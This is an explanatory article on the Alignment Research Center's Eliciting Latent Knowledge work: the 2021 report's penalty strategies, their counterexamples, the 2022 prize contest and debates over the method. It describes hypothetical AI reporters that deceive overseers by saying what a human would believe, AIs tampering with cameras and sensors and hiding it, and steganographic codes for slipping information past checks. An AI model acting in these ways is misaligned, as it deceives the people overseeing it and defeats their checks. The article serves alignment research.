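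A larger *λ* would not change the last column, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The owner would also get no warning when passing 20 billion nodes, because the reporter would still answer every training question correctly.

The computation the human simulator needs probably grows with the predictor, though. It does the best inference it can, which can be very hard. A larger predictor recognises cleverer tricks, and to match the labels the human simulator has to find those tricks by its own reasoning in the human net, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the human simulator needs one extra step for every 5,000 nodes in the predictor. It then needs 2 million + *N*/5,000 steps, which is always more than the direct translator's *N*/10,000, so the penalty favours the direct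 translator at every predictor size.

The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to happen. Some problems are almost unlimited in difficulty, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the predictor might be unable to solve them either, which would give the direct translator no advantage. If the questions that the direct translator can answer need only moderately difficult inference in the human net, the amount of computation the human simulator needs stops growing, and the invented table applies again. The counterexample therefore needs a very large predictor and a training set whose problems are not too hard for human-style reasoning.

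Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They cannot rule out a clever dataset that gives the direct translator a large enough advantage, and they leave the search for one to further research. The dataset would have to contain problems that are hard for a human simulator, and direct translation would have to save more time on them than any other shortcut. They would even be content if direct translation were not quite the best strategy, as long as the fastest reporter used it somewhere in its computation, because they think the hardest part of the problem would then be over.

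### A penalty on reading late stages of the predictor

The human simulator is also suspicious because it needs the finished forecast of the video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can use facts the predictor worked out earlier. The sixth strategy lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's results it reads and penalizes it for all the computation used to produce them. Christiano and colleagues compare this with attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring those attached to early layers.

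The penalty must also include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, for almost no penalty, and recompute everything else itself. In the pseudocode, the reporter receives only the inputs and the random numbers from which the predictor computes its nodes. To use a node's value, the reporter has to compute it, and the time this takes counts toward the penalty.

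This makes the human simulator need more computation as the predictor grows, which the fifth strategy could not guarantee. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor's computation reaches the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the end of the video to determine whether a viewer will see the rip.

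The breaker looks for a shortcut. If the predictor is so large that each further node takes a lot of time to process, a reporter can save time by checking as it goes whether the answer is already certain. An honest reporter can stop and answer "the diamond is in the room" once it finds an argument that the diamond will be there. A bad reporter can also stop if it finds an argument that people will believe the diamond is there, so it has more chances to stop early. If this saves time even occasionally during training, the penalty favours the bad reporter.

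The harm appears when a highly competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in its place. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At the time of the tampering, it is still unclear whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will not believe it did, so the bad reporter immediately answers that the diamond is safe. The robber may not even be a person, because the vault's own search may select this kind of tampering if no other kind makes the reporter answer "safe".

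### A penalty on working with many predictors

The seventh strategy penalises a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with, in addition to penalising complexity or computation time. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To determine whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's net are equal, and its answers would be meaningless if somebody rearranged the nodes. The human simulator needs only the location of the video, so it would work equally well with any predictor that stores the video in the same place.

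This strategy addresses the complexity counterexample, in which the direct translator lost because the dictionary was too long. Anyone who knows the human net and has the dictionary also knows a good deal about the predictor's net. If the dictionary's parameters can also help specify the predictor, the predictor and direct translator together might need fewer parameters than the predictor and human simulator. Christiano had used a related idea in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (May 2021), where honest answers were meant to make up for their complexity by narrowing down the possible models of the human. A follow-up two months later, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, lists numerous problems with that proposal and patches for some of them.

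Counting all possible predictors is out of the question, so Christiano and colleagues estimate how hard it is to find another one that fits the reporter. Let *θ* be the parameters of the predictor and *ρ* those of the reporter. *I*(*θ*, *ρ*) measures how implausible people find the reporter's answers, given the videos that the predictor forecasts. The penalty uses

*L*(*θ*) = *I*(*θ*, *ρ*) + ‖*θ*‖²,

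where ‖*θ*‖² stands for the complexity of the predictor. An optimisation starts from the actual predictor and looks for an alternative *θ′* that makes *L* as small as possible. The penalty is then

*L*(*θ*) − *L*(*θ′*) + ‖*ρ*‖².

With a human simulator, a much simpler predictor can produce equally plausible answers, so the difference between *L*(*θ*) and *L*(*θ′*) is large. The difference is small for a direct translator because hardly any simpler predictor can do this. The plausibility check has to be strict about probabilities. Otherwise the simplest alternative would be a predictor that assigns certainty to nothing interesting ever happening, and any reporter could give plausible answers with it.

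The breaker answers with a reporter that memorises the predictor. Before answering each question, the reporter checks a random part of the predictor it is given against the memorised one. It outputs nonsense if they differ and answers as a human simulator if they match. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score, and the checks take hardly any time.

Memorising would usually require many parameters, which would raise the complexity penalty. The breaker therefore chooses a predictor that is enormous but simple to describe. A low-level model of physics could be like this, because a vast number of atoms obey the same few laws. The predictor's size defeats the penalties on complexity and time, and its short description makes it easy to memorise. Such a predictor would have to reuse the same parameters in different parts of its net.

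Christiano and colleagues see a weak point in this test case. A predictor also needs a description of the world's starting state, including that a room may contain people and how people behave, and this description cannot be short. They doubt that this saves the strategy, because both reporters completely describe how people answer questions and so help equally to shorten that part of the predictor. The human simulator is still simpler, and savings in the rest of the predictor would have to make up the difference. They say, however, that the question "isn't completely settled".

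### A penalty on inconsistency across inputs

A reporter that has memorised the predictor still answers as a deceived person would, but comparing many of its answers might reveal this. Suppose two plans both involve tampering and lead to almost the same actions and videos, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only where people can see it, it is probably a human simulator. The eighth strategy runs the predictor on many inputs and penalises such patterns.

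Christiano had described a similar intuition in June 2021. A small change to a situation with a real cat gives another with a real cat, perhaps in a slightly different place, and a small change to one with a hacked camera gives another hacked camera, perhaps with the hack visible. The direct translator gives similar answers for similar situations, whereas the human simulator reports a real cat when the hack is perfect and something quite different when it is slightly clumsier. Christiano found the idea appealing but could not see how to turn it into a method, because it is hard to identify "the same small change" inside a net that nobody understands. A later suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also relies on situations that look identical on video, and rewards reporters whose answers vary more.

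Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example of one suspicious pattern. A robber intends to steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Averaged over many plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans have an innocent-looking property *X*, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this connection, so it estimates a 49% chance of tampering when *X* is present. People can see *X* but do not understand it, so their estimate stays at 1%.

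When *X* is present, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, 49% through tampering and 1% through a successful defence. The human simulator uses the same forecast of the video but divides the 50% between the two causes as a person would. A person considers them equally likely, so the simulator assigns about 25% to each.

| If *X* is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
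|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Chance that the vault stops the robber | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |
| Chance of both, according to the reporter | about 0.5% | less than 1% |

The human simulator almost never reports both events together, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. The events might not be quite independent in reality, since the vault may have resources for only one of them, but the human simulator's answers would still make them seem far more mutually exclusive than they are. A penalty on such correlations would favour the direct translator.

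The strategy may also make dishonesty require a lot of computation. The human simulator processes each input separately. To pass the checks, a reporter has to keep its answers consistent across inputs without knowing which ones the checker will choose from exponentially many possibilities. The 2021 report compares this with a result from complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions two provers. If the provers cannot communicate, the verifier can check far more claims than with a single prover, because neither prover knows what the other has had to answer. Christiano and colleagues hope that staying consistent might take the least computation when the reporter tells the truth.

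The breaker needs a bad reporter that can pass the checks and is easier to compute than direct translation. For the correlation check, the 2021 report sketches one that starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for properties like *X* that would expose it, and adjusts its answers to push the suspicious correlation the other way while leaving the forecast of the video unchanged. This reporter may look more consistent than the direct translator, because the human net contains real errors and an honest reporter does not always confirm what people expect.

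To adjust its answers correctly, this reporter has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe. It could do this by running the predictor on many inputs, but that would take a lot of computation if the predictor is large. The breaker therefore assumes that a model of intermediate size can find the same human errors. For instance, the human net might have *n* nodes, the intermediate model 2*n*, and the predictor 10<sup>12</sup> × *n*. The reporter could then run the intermediate model many times and still use much less computation than direct translation.

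The authors also give a more general reason to expect that a reporter can cheat. If no false story could pass the checks, the checks alone would establish the truth. In practice, people often have several consistent stories and choose among them with rules of thumb, such as the assumption that simple models that worked in the past will continue to work. Christiano and colleagues call their case against the eighth strategy "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large computational advantage.

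### How far the authors trust the counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues do not call any of the eight counterexamples conclusive. They write that the approaches "just unambiguously fail", but this refers only to whether the model knew better. It is less certain that training would produce the bad reporter. That depends on how complex the possible reporters are and how much computation they use, which Christiano and colleagues compare mostly through informal arguments. They are most doubtful when the penalty concerns computation.

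The researchers first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator. By the end of the eight rounds, several of their penalties did so in the simplest version of the problem, and they wondered whether only technical difficulties remained.

The report also mentions more complicated ideas for which its authors had no clear counterexample. One builds on how the sixth strategy failed. The bad reporter in that round may have to use direct translation internally, along with shortcuts such as stopping when people are sure to be fooled. Imitative generalisation might let people learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces. People could then use both to score well in training and drop the shortcuts when they want true answers. The authors considered it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough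 to make this possible.

The researchers were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. If objects tend to stay where they are, the predictor must represent this somehow, and the direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect that representation. The human simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story that people will find consistent. A training method that could distinguish these reasons might be hard to game, but the researchers did not yet know how to define a "reason" or compute one.

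If the authors had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data rather than rely on a single strategy. They would distrust a plan if even one reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that fails on new cases most likely fails by saying what a person would say, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only a few reporters give it. The authors thought this approach might work for ontology identification, but would almost certainly break down in large models that learn to optimise for themselves.

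## Outside proposals and the 2022 prize contest

The strategies in the 2021 report came from a small group that worked closely together, so its members might all have missed the same idea. Researchers elsewhere soon suggested other strategies. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Paul Christiano replied to proposals by David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. He claimed that the failures he described were possible, not that they were likely.

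The proposals rest on the hopes that further sensors or experiments would expose tampering and that hidden tampering resembles tampering people can see.

### Further sensors and experiments

The simplest version withholds some sensors from the predictor. It learns to forecast only the main camera's footage, while the people who label the training cases also see readings from, say, a microphone and a seismograph. These labelers notice some tampering that the camera misses, so a reporter that imitates someone who watches only the camera gets those cases wrong.

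Christiano's counterexample is a human simulator that also predicts the extra sensors' readings, then answers as a person who saw all the readings would. This need not take much more computation. The AI may easily detect the sensors or infer their locations from the owner's past behaviour, and when unsure it can proceed with an imagined reading.

The owner could also ask a model for readings from many sensors that nobody has installed. During training, the owner installs randomly chosen sensors, and the model learns to predict each one's reading from its description. But every description in training belongs to a real sensor. If the model knows that a sensor does not exist, it may predict what happens when somebody types a false description into the records, rather than what the sensor would have shown.

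Even a perfect set of sensors might not be enough. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with imitations. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of the shell and then a yolk. More realistically, the AI might search for sensors and tamper with any it finds. If asked what another sensor would have shown, the AI would then be correct to give the tampered reading.

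Another option is to investigate afterwards. A second AI might guide people through building an X-ray machine that shows the room to be empty. This fails if the first AI has also tampered with the instruments that record the result or the motors that carry out the experiment. It could disable even instruments it needs itself, because it may have built others or may hide the information it needs in a harmless-looking video.

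The second AI could also fake the evidence by tampering with the sensors itself. The owner might try to tell real exposure from fakery by counting steps, assuming that revealing existing tampering is quicker than tampering from scratch. In Christiano's counterexample, undoing and revealing 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering takes *N* steps. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes only 10 to undo, so the test detects it. But an attempt of 3,100 steps takes 300 to undo, which is longer than the whole simple attempt took, so the most thorough tampering looks the safest.

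### Hidden tampering that resembles visible tampering

An AI that takes over a camera has to choose what the camera will show. If it chose something physically impossible, people would notice at once, even though almost all its actions would be the same as if it had chosen something believable. The owner could therefore distrust any plan that closely resembles one with visible tampering, without understanding how either plan works.

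The counterexample is a plan that stops working if anything in it changes. In Christiano's extreme case, the AI computes a short code, called a hash, from its next 50,000 actions. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless the actions match the code. Changing action 34,279 to make the tampering visible would trigger the device, so no tampering would happen. A less contrived case is an environment so chaotic that a change at step 17 alters which actions are possible at step 140. Hidden and visible tampering may then be similar in a way that is meaningful to the AI, even though the sequences of actions look quite different to a person.

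### The rules of the contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited anyone to propose a training strategy. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposal, with a deadline of 15 February 2022. ARC also gave Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit between $1,000 and $5,000 each for proposals they had already made.

An entry could win a prize without solving the problem. To win $5,000, it had to handle every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the test case. The full $50,000 was for a proposal ARC had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could post a counterexample in the comments, which later entries also had to handle.

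The rules listed nine features of a hard test case. A strategy had to work when all nine held at once, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted each other. Most came from the report's own rounds, such as a predictor of any size whose concepts take arbitrarily long to translate. Two came from Christiano's replies: there may be no further action that would reveal the tampering, and the plan may have no recognisable similarity to one with visible tampering.

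ARC also told entrants that it doubted, as it had in the report, that better data would be enough. It favoured strategies that "open up the black box" by penalising something about the model's structure, and it held proposals that penalised only behaviour to a higher standard. Friedl and colleagues later proved a related limit on training that depends only on a model's behaviour.

ARC judged the entries at its own discretion and acknowledged that the rules were not fully precise. According to Holden Karnofsky's essay *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, and the contest was mostly a way to find people to hire. Karnofsky was ineligible for a prize because he sat on ARC's board, but he entered anyway, and his proposals would otherwise have earned $15,000.

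In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* gives a total of $70,000 for eight people but lists only seven different names. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and the largest was $20,000, less than the top award on offer.

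### Reporters that help another AI

ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples that defeated them. The largest family contains 16 of the 29 winning entries on ARC's list.

These proposals improve on the simpler idea of rewarding a reporter whose answers vary between plans that look identical on video. A bad reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers vary a great deal but give no information about the diamond.

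The entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful answers rather than varied ones. In the most common version, a second AI sees the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal values, and the reporter scores well if the guesses are good. Random stories should do little to improve the guesses, especially if the second AI has limited computing power.

ARC's first reply was steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent text. A reporter can encode information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. In an invented example with 1,000 such yes-or-no questions, each true answer has an independent 10% chance of being "yes". Honest answers carry about 0.47 bits each, or 470 bits in total, but a reporter that ignores the truth and uses "yes" and "no" as a code can send 1,000 bits. Because ARC thought such channels were almost always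 available, entries that failed in this way received only an honourable mention.

Better entries allowed only short answers and required them to be consistent with one another, which makes a code much harder to compute. To break these entries, ARC had to assume that some facts can vary without contradicting anything else, such as events on the far side of the moon. An owner can leave out questions about the moon. But if tampering is plausible, the video also leaves much of what happened in the vault undetermined, including whether there was tampering, so the reporter can use its answer about tampering as part of its code. ARC was not sure that a reporter could compute such a code efficiently in general. It considered this a substantial further assumption and awarded these entries prizes.

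### Reporters whose answers change gradually

Sam Marks, who received the $20,000 prize, is the only winner listed under another approach. In his example, a robber covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen goes up in 1 second on the first attempt and in half the previous time on each later one, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts but says the diamond is safe on the tenth, although the ninth and tenth are almost identical. Christiano had noticed the same pattern with the hacked cat camera, and a penalty on sudden changes would exploit it.

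Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult. Comparing the predictor's internal values may not work, because they may not change gradually with the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then jump more than the human simulator's. One could train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but it is unclear whether one always exists. Even in ordinary physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

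### Reporters that see only part of the predictor

Six winning entries limited how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter may read. This limit is meant to keep the human simulator from using the finished video. The report's penalty on reading late stages of the predictor has the same purpose.

If the reporter chooses which values to read for each question, nearly the same counterexample applies, because it sometimes takes fewer values to establish what people will believe than to establish the truth. The owner could instead fix the values for each question in advance, but a predictor that keeps a list of claims in its own language may store a given fact in a different place each time. A third version gives many reporters random selections of values, in the hope that some contain enough for translation but not for simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer values, almost every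 selection that allows translation also allows simulation.

Two further entries compressed the predictor's state instead. A separate model would shorten the state so that it could still be used to answer many questions but would no longer reveal what the video showed. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that works out what a person would believe and stores only that. This takes less space than an honest summary because it discards everything people would not understand. But the simplest way to do this involves going through every possible world, and ARC conceded that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

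### Reporters trained in small steps

Three winning entries proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. The penalty then applies to the difference between one reporter and the next, rather than to the whole reporter. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that becomes honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

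Suppose, with invented numbers, that updating an honest reporter for the next predictor takes 50 new parameters, while switching to a human simulator takes 1,000. The honest update is smaller at every such step. But a predictor may acquire a second method of prediction. In the Game of Life, it might start to model moving objects as well as single cells, and average the two forecasts. Even if the new method has little weight at first, an honest reporter needs a whole new translation for it. If that takes 5,000 parameters, adding a human simulator for the new method takes fewer. Whether the resulting reporter is honest about a fact then depends on how the predictor represents that fact.

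ARC's replies to other proposals followed the same pattern:

| Proposal | ARC's reply |
|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if another model can easily use its workings to predict human behaviour | A human simulator with such scrambled workings that nobody can adapt it to another task |
| Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, rerun the predictor and check that the new answers make sense | A reporter that recognises the change, reads off the imagined fact and answers as a person would |
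| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons as people do, so that honest translation saves effort | A predictor that describes an imaginary computer in the room, so that the helper runs whatever calculation the predictor needs |
| Train on increasingly careful human judgements and hope the reporter extrapolates to the truth | A reporter that imitates a judge better than any in training who still misses some tampering |
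| Train in realistic simulations, where the correct answers are available | Such simulations are too hard to build, and honesty in them may not carry over to the real world |

### What the convergence is evidence for

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but most explored approaches it had also considered. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This convergence is some evidence that the 2021 report had not overlooked an easy solution. If a simple penalty could pass all the published test cases and a newcomer could find it in a few weeks, one of the 197 proposals would probably have contained it.

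The strength of the evidence depends on how independently people searched. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If 90 of the 100 fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably included about 90% of the lake's fish, but only if both nets could reach all of them. The entrants started from the same report by Christiano and colleagues, with its Bayes nets and two reporters, and ARC had told them which kinds of solution it favoured. They also read one another's comments. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, a recipient of an earlier prize estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without a comment by Scott Viteri, and he proposed giving Viteri a quarter of the money. The contest is therefore better evidence about strategies close to the report's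 own than about those that start from a different picture of the problem.

The convergence also cannot show that the counterexamples are sound. ARC set the problem, sorted the entries and decided what defeated them, with no outside referee. If one of ARC's assumptions were impossible, it would wrongly reject every entry that depended on that point, and the entries would look just as similar. Deciding whether a counterexample was new also took judgement. The one against reporters that choose what to read had the same structure as the report's but was not technically the same, and ARC found it somewhat ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It also said it had no doubt made mistakes, but did not plan to correct them for lack of time.

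## What a hypothetical counterexample can establish

During the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered dozens of proposals with hypothetical cases. Nobody had built a SmartVault or trained a human simulator. What such a case proves depends on the claim it is used against.

### One case against a claim about all cases

Let *S* be a training strategy and *w* a plausible world, including how the predictor reasons there and which reporters training could find. Let *H*(*S*, *w*) mean that *S* reliably yields an honest reporter in *w*. A builder who wins the game has found a strategy that works in every plausible world:

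there is an *S* such that, for every *w*, *H*(*S*, *w*).

The breaker can defeat a given *S* with a single *w* in which *H*(*S*, *w*) is false. Similarly, the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd, although it is the only exception among infinitely many.

| Claim | What would establish it | Is one coherent counterexample enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This strategy does not always work | One plausible world in which it fails | Yes |
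| This strategy usually fails | Evidence about which reporters training actually finds | No |
| This strategy always works | An argument that covers every plausible world | No, and neither is a failure to find one |
| No strategy always works | A plausible failure for every possible strategy | Only if it defeats every possible strategy |

The eight rounds in the 2021 report established claims of the first kind, if their test cases are plausible. They did not establish the last claim, because people can still invent strategies that nobody has tried. A single world that defeats every strategy would be a stronger result than a different failure for each strategy. In such a world, a builder would lose even after learning exactly how the predictor works. ARC's contest rules came closer to this by combining nine difficult features in one test case, but entrants tried only a limited number of strategies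 against it.

A commenter on Christiano's methodology compared it to counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique for writing software automatically. Suppose a computer has to find a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers from 0 to 255. It first tries "return the first number", and a checker finds that this fails for 3 and 5. The next candidate has to handle that pair, so the computer tries "return the second number", which fails for 5 and 3. The third candidate compares the numbers and returns the larger. The checker tests all 65,536 pairs and finds no failure, so the program is correct.

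The breaker does the checker's job, but nobody has a list of all plausible worlds to check, so a strategy that survives the game has survived only the cases people thought of. Christiano did not think this gap would matter until some algorithm survived the game. At that point, he wrote in the comments under *My research methodology*, researchers could start asking why failure stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that there are none. Experiments would still be needed too. A theorist might show that honest training takes only a limited amount more resources than ordinary training, but it would take measurement to find out whether it needs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much, and that difference matters a great deal.

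### Whether a failure exists and how common it is

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that something is searching for your mistakes. If a misaligned AI looks for a plan that ten clever reviewers will approve, it doesn't help much that only a tiny share of plans would fool them. Another is that most of the available options are bad, even though nothing is deliberately choosing the bad ones. The essay puts gradient descent in this second group. If half the models it might find were aligned, training would have a 50% chance of producing an aligned one. So it matters how common the bad models are, and their existence alone proves little. The essay's author admits confusing these two arguments until shortly before writing it.

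The SmartVault involves both kinds of selection. Worst-case reasoning clearly suits the search over plans, which can pick out even a very rare plan that fools the reporter. It suits training less clearly, because the risk there depends on how often training produces a human simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 training runs would produce one. An owner who trains one reporter then has a 1% chance of getting a human simulator. The breaker's story shows only that a human simulator could emerge, and the story would be the same if the number were 1 or 990.

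The 1% could also mean a 1% chance that all neural networks of this kind generalise towards the human simulator. In that case, the 1,000 runs would all succeed or all fail together, and training more reporters would not reduce the risk. Choosing between these readings requires knowledge of real networks.

ARC assumes the worst case about training as well because it wants a solution that does not depend on such facts. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this with cryptographers' assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. Cryptographers know this is usually untrue, but a method that works under this assumption also works when fewer people are listening, and if no method works, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out in some other way. A comment under that post adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than realistic cases. It is the second-simplest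 assumption, after the assumption that the problem never arises. When ARC announced its prizes, it said that situations like those in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

One participant in the contest later wrote that it would be more natural to rank proposals by how much they would probably reduce the risk. Counterexamples help a little with that ranking. The counterexample to having an operator label their own tricks requires mainly that the AI knows something people do not. The counterexample to penalizing a reporter for working with many predictors requires a predictor that is enormous, simple to describe and built by reusing the same few parameters. Other things being equal, a strategy that fails only under such special conditions is more likely to work, but nobody can estimate how likely those conditions are without evidence about real models.

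Christiano and colleagues expected their counterexamples to be useful even without a worst-case solution, because they show what to measure. For a penalty on computation time, for example, developers could measure how quickly each reporter's running time grows as the predictor gets larger.

### How plausible a story has to be

The breaker's case has to be plausible, but Christiano interprets "plausible" broadly. He included the story about an AI that predicts everything from atoms partly to show how broadly. He finds it extremely difficult to tell stories about future AI that are both completely concrete and realistic, so he expects them to sound stranger as he adds detail. He accepts a strange story unless it contradicts a clear assumption about reality that a solution might rely on.

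Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. He was thinking of iterated amplification, a proposal for training trustworthy AI assistants. Critics had objected early on that it would struggle to translate between two languages with the help of people who knew only one of them. Christiano later published a more general story about knowledge that such assistants could not reach, then started on a different algorithm. Shah saw this story as a clearer form of the old objection and wanted to know what had changed.

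Christiano answered that he could probably always have told some story about how iterated amplification might fail. Until mid-2017, he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He saw no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. A failure story was enough to show that the current version did not always work, but his decision to move on also depended on whether he expected to be able to repair it, and the game has no rule for judging that.

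In another exchange, a commenter worried that one could defeat every algorithm by objecting that developers cannot fully control what patterns of thought a model learns or how it will apply them in new circumstances. Christiano did not consider this objection enough, because a story has to end with something bad happening. He would ask which pattern the model had learned, what the new circumstances were, and why the combination led to disaster. He would fill in details until he found a contradiction or became convinced that the remaining details could be filled in consistently. He could not specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he eventually had to stop and accept the story. The commenter replied that this took a fair amount of intuition and that he could not yet reproduce Christiano's.

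A further commenter proposed a scale of five attitudes to a safety scheme and placed Christiano at the third.

| Attitude | When the researcher is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical case | After a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | A hard search finds no plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | A hard search finds no logically and physically possible failure |
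| Security mindset | There is also a written argument that the scheme will not fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely true |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has argued for the last of these attitudes in AI safety. The commenter pointed out that Christiano's position on the scale depends on what counts as plausible, because a loose standard turns the worst case into ordinary paranoia and a strict one turns it into the typical case. Christiano agreed that the third and fourth attitudes lie on a spectrum and saw no need for a firm line between them. It is progress if the most plausible failure anyone can find becomes less plausible over time. He thought of the fifth attitude as a later stopping point for the same method, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before then.

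The game therefore has no fixed standard, so people can disagree about what a breaker's win means. Someone who finds the memorising reporter in the seventh round too contrived can reject the breaker's win there without making a logical mistake. The human simulator in the baseline round is harder to reject because it requires only a model that has learned to predict its labellers.

### Objections to the game

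Many people told Christiano that the models in his stories are very unrealistic, because real neural networks do not simply simulate physics or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms. He agreed, but he expected powerful models to take some steps that resemble logical deduction or the updating of probabilities. He had seen no safety technique that works only when a model's reasoning is complicated, so he thought a technique that fails on simple reasoning would probably fail on complicated reasoning too.

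He considered one way complexity might help. A larger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a convenient property, such as a neuron whose behaviour is easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. Suppose each part independently has a 1% chance of being easy to understand. A model with 10 parts then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such part, and a model with 1,000 parts has a chance above 99.99%. But the chance that all 1,000 parts are easy to understand is practically zero, and a worst-case guarantee may need every part to be.

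The report also assumes that people reason with Bayes nets. When a reader asked why, a project participant defended the assumption as part of the worst case, arguing that safety methods should not fail beings whose values we want to protect just because they reason with a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues also tried other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

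These replies work against a builder who says only that reality is messier, but they are weaker if the builder can name a common feature of real networks that makes honest reporters easy to find. The counterexample then shows that the strategy depends on this feature, and the next step is to check whether future models will have it.

Other critics thought the task was impossible because any algorithm would surely go badly wrong under some conditions. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that it was possible, but he said this estimate came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. His main argument was that researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often solve a problem or find out why they cannot. They have done neither for some problems, such as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose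 solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. Even there, they have learned why certain kinds of proof will not settle the question. One of Christiano's biggest concerns about the method was that his task might be infeasible. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no major theoretical insights were forthcoming and only empirical work would matter, and he wanted theoretical and empirical research to continue in parallel.

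The lack of a definition of knowledge is less of a problem for a single counterexample, because the breaker can choose a clear case. Christiano and colleagues give one example that is unclear and one that is clear. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he answers "7" because tiny machines have influenced a neuron in his brain. People expect no explanation beyond randomness, so an AI that calls the answer random has not clearly lied. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob answers "Paris". If a machine computed that answer in place of the part of his brain that remembers such facts, the claim that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school is clearly false.

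The missing definition is a greater problem for anyone who tries to prove that ELK is impossible, because they have to deal with every possible strategy and cannot set the unclear cases aside so easily. One of the report's authors observed in a discussion that impossibility arguments often rely on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows the answer.

Another objection is that the breaker has an answer to everything. After the contest, a participant asked about proposals to train many reporters and then pick out the honest one. ARC would have considered the problem basically solved if a person could tell which of two reporters was the direct translator, but its counterexample was that the person might not think of a clever way to do so. This counterexample works only against proposals that leave the decisive idea to somebody else. Once a builder explains how to recognise the direct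 translator, the breaker has to find a case in which that test fails.

The participant's test was to look for reporters that behave differently from the majority, because if training usually produces human simulators, the unusual reporters are more likely to be honest. The reply was that a human simulator can be modified in exponentially many ways, each of which changes its behaviour on new inputs, so most of the unusual reporters would still be human simulators. The participant accepted this specific argument against the test.

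The sharpest disagreement concerned Christiano's expectation that a solution exists. His post originally called a model that deceives people and resists correction "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". A commenter found this bizarre, because both of them agreed that such behaviour is the default result of strongly optimising for almost any goal. Nobody could yet even outline the code that would prevent it. The commenter feared that newcomers would conclude from the post that the danger arises only if somebody adds something unusual to a model.

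Christiano changed the wording and explained his view with an example. It would be a strange and extreme failure if opening a compressed file made a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. Programmers should be able to prevent this whatever the facts about compression turn out to be, though it may well happen if they take no precautions. He felt the same way about a program that searches for ingenious ways to kill him.

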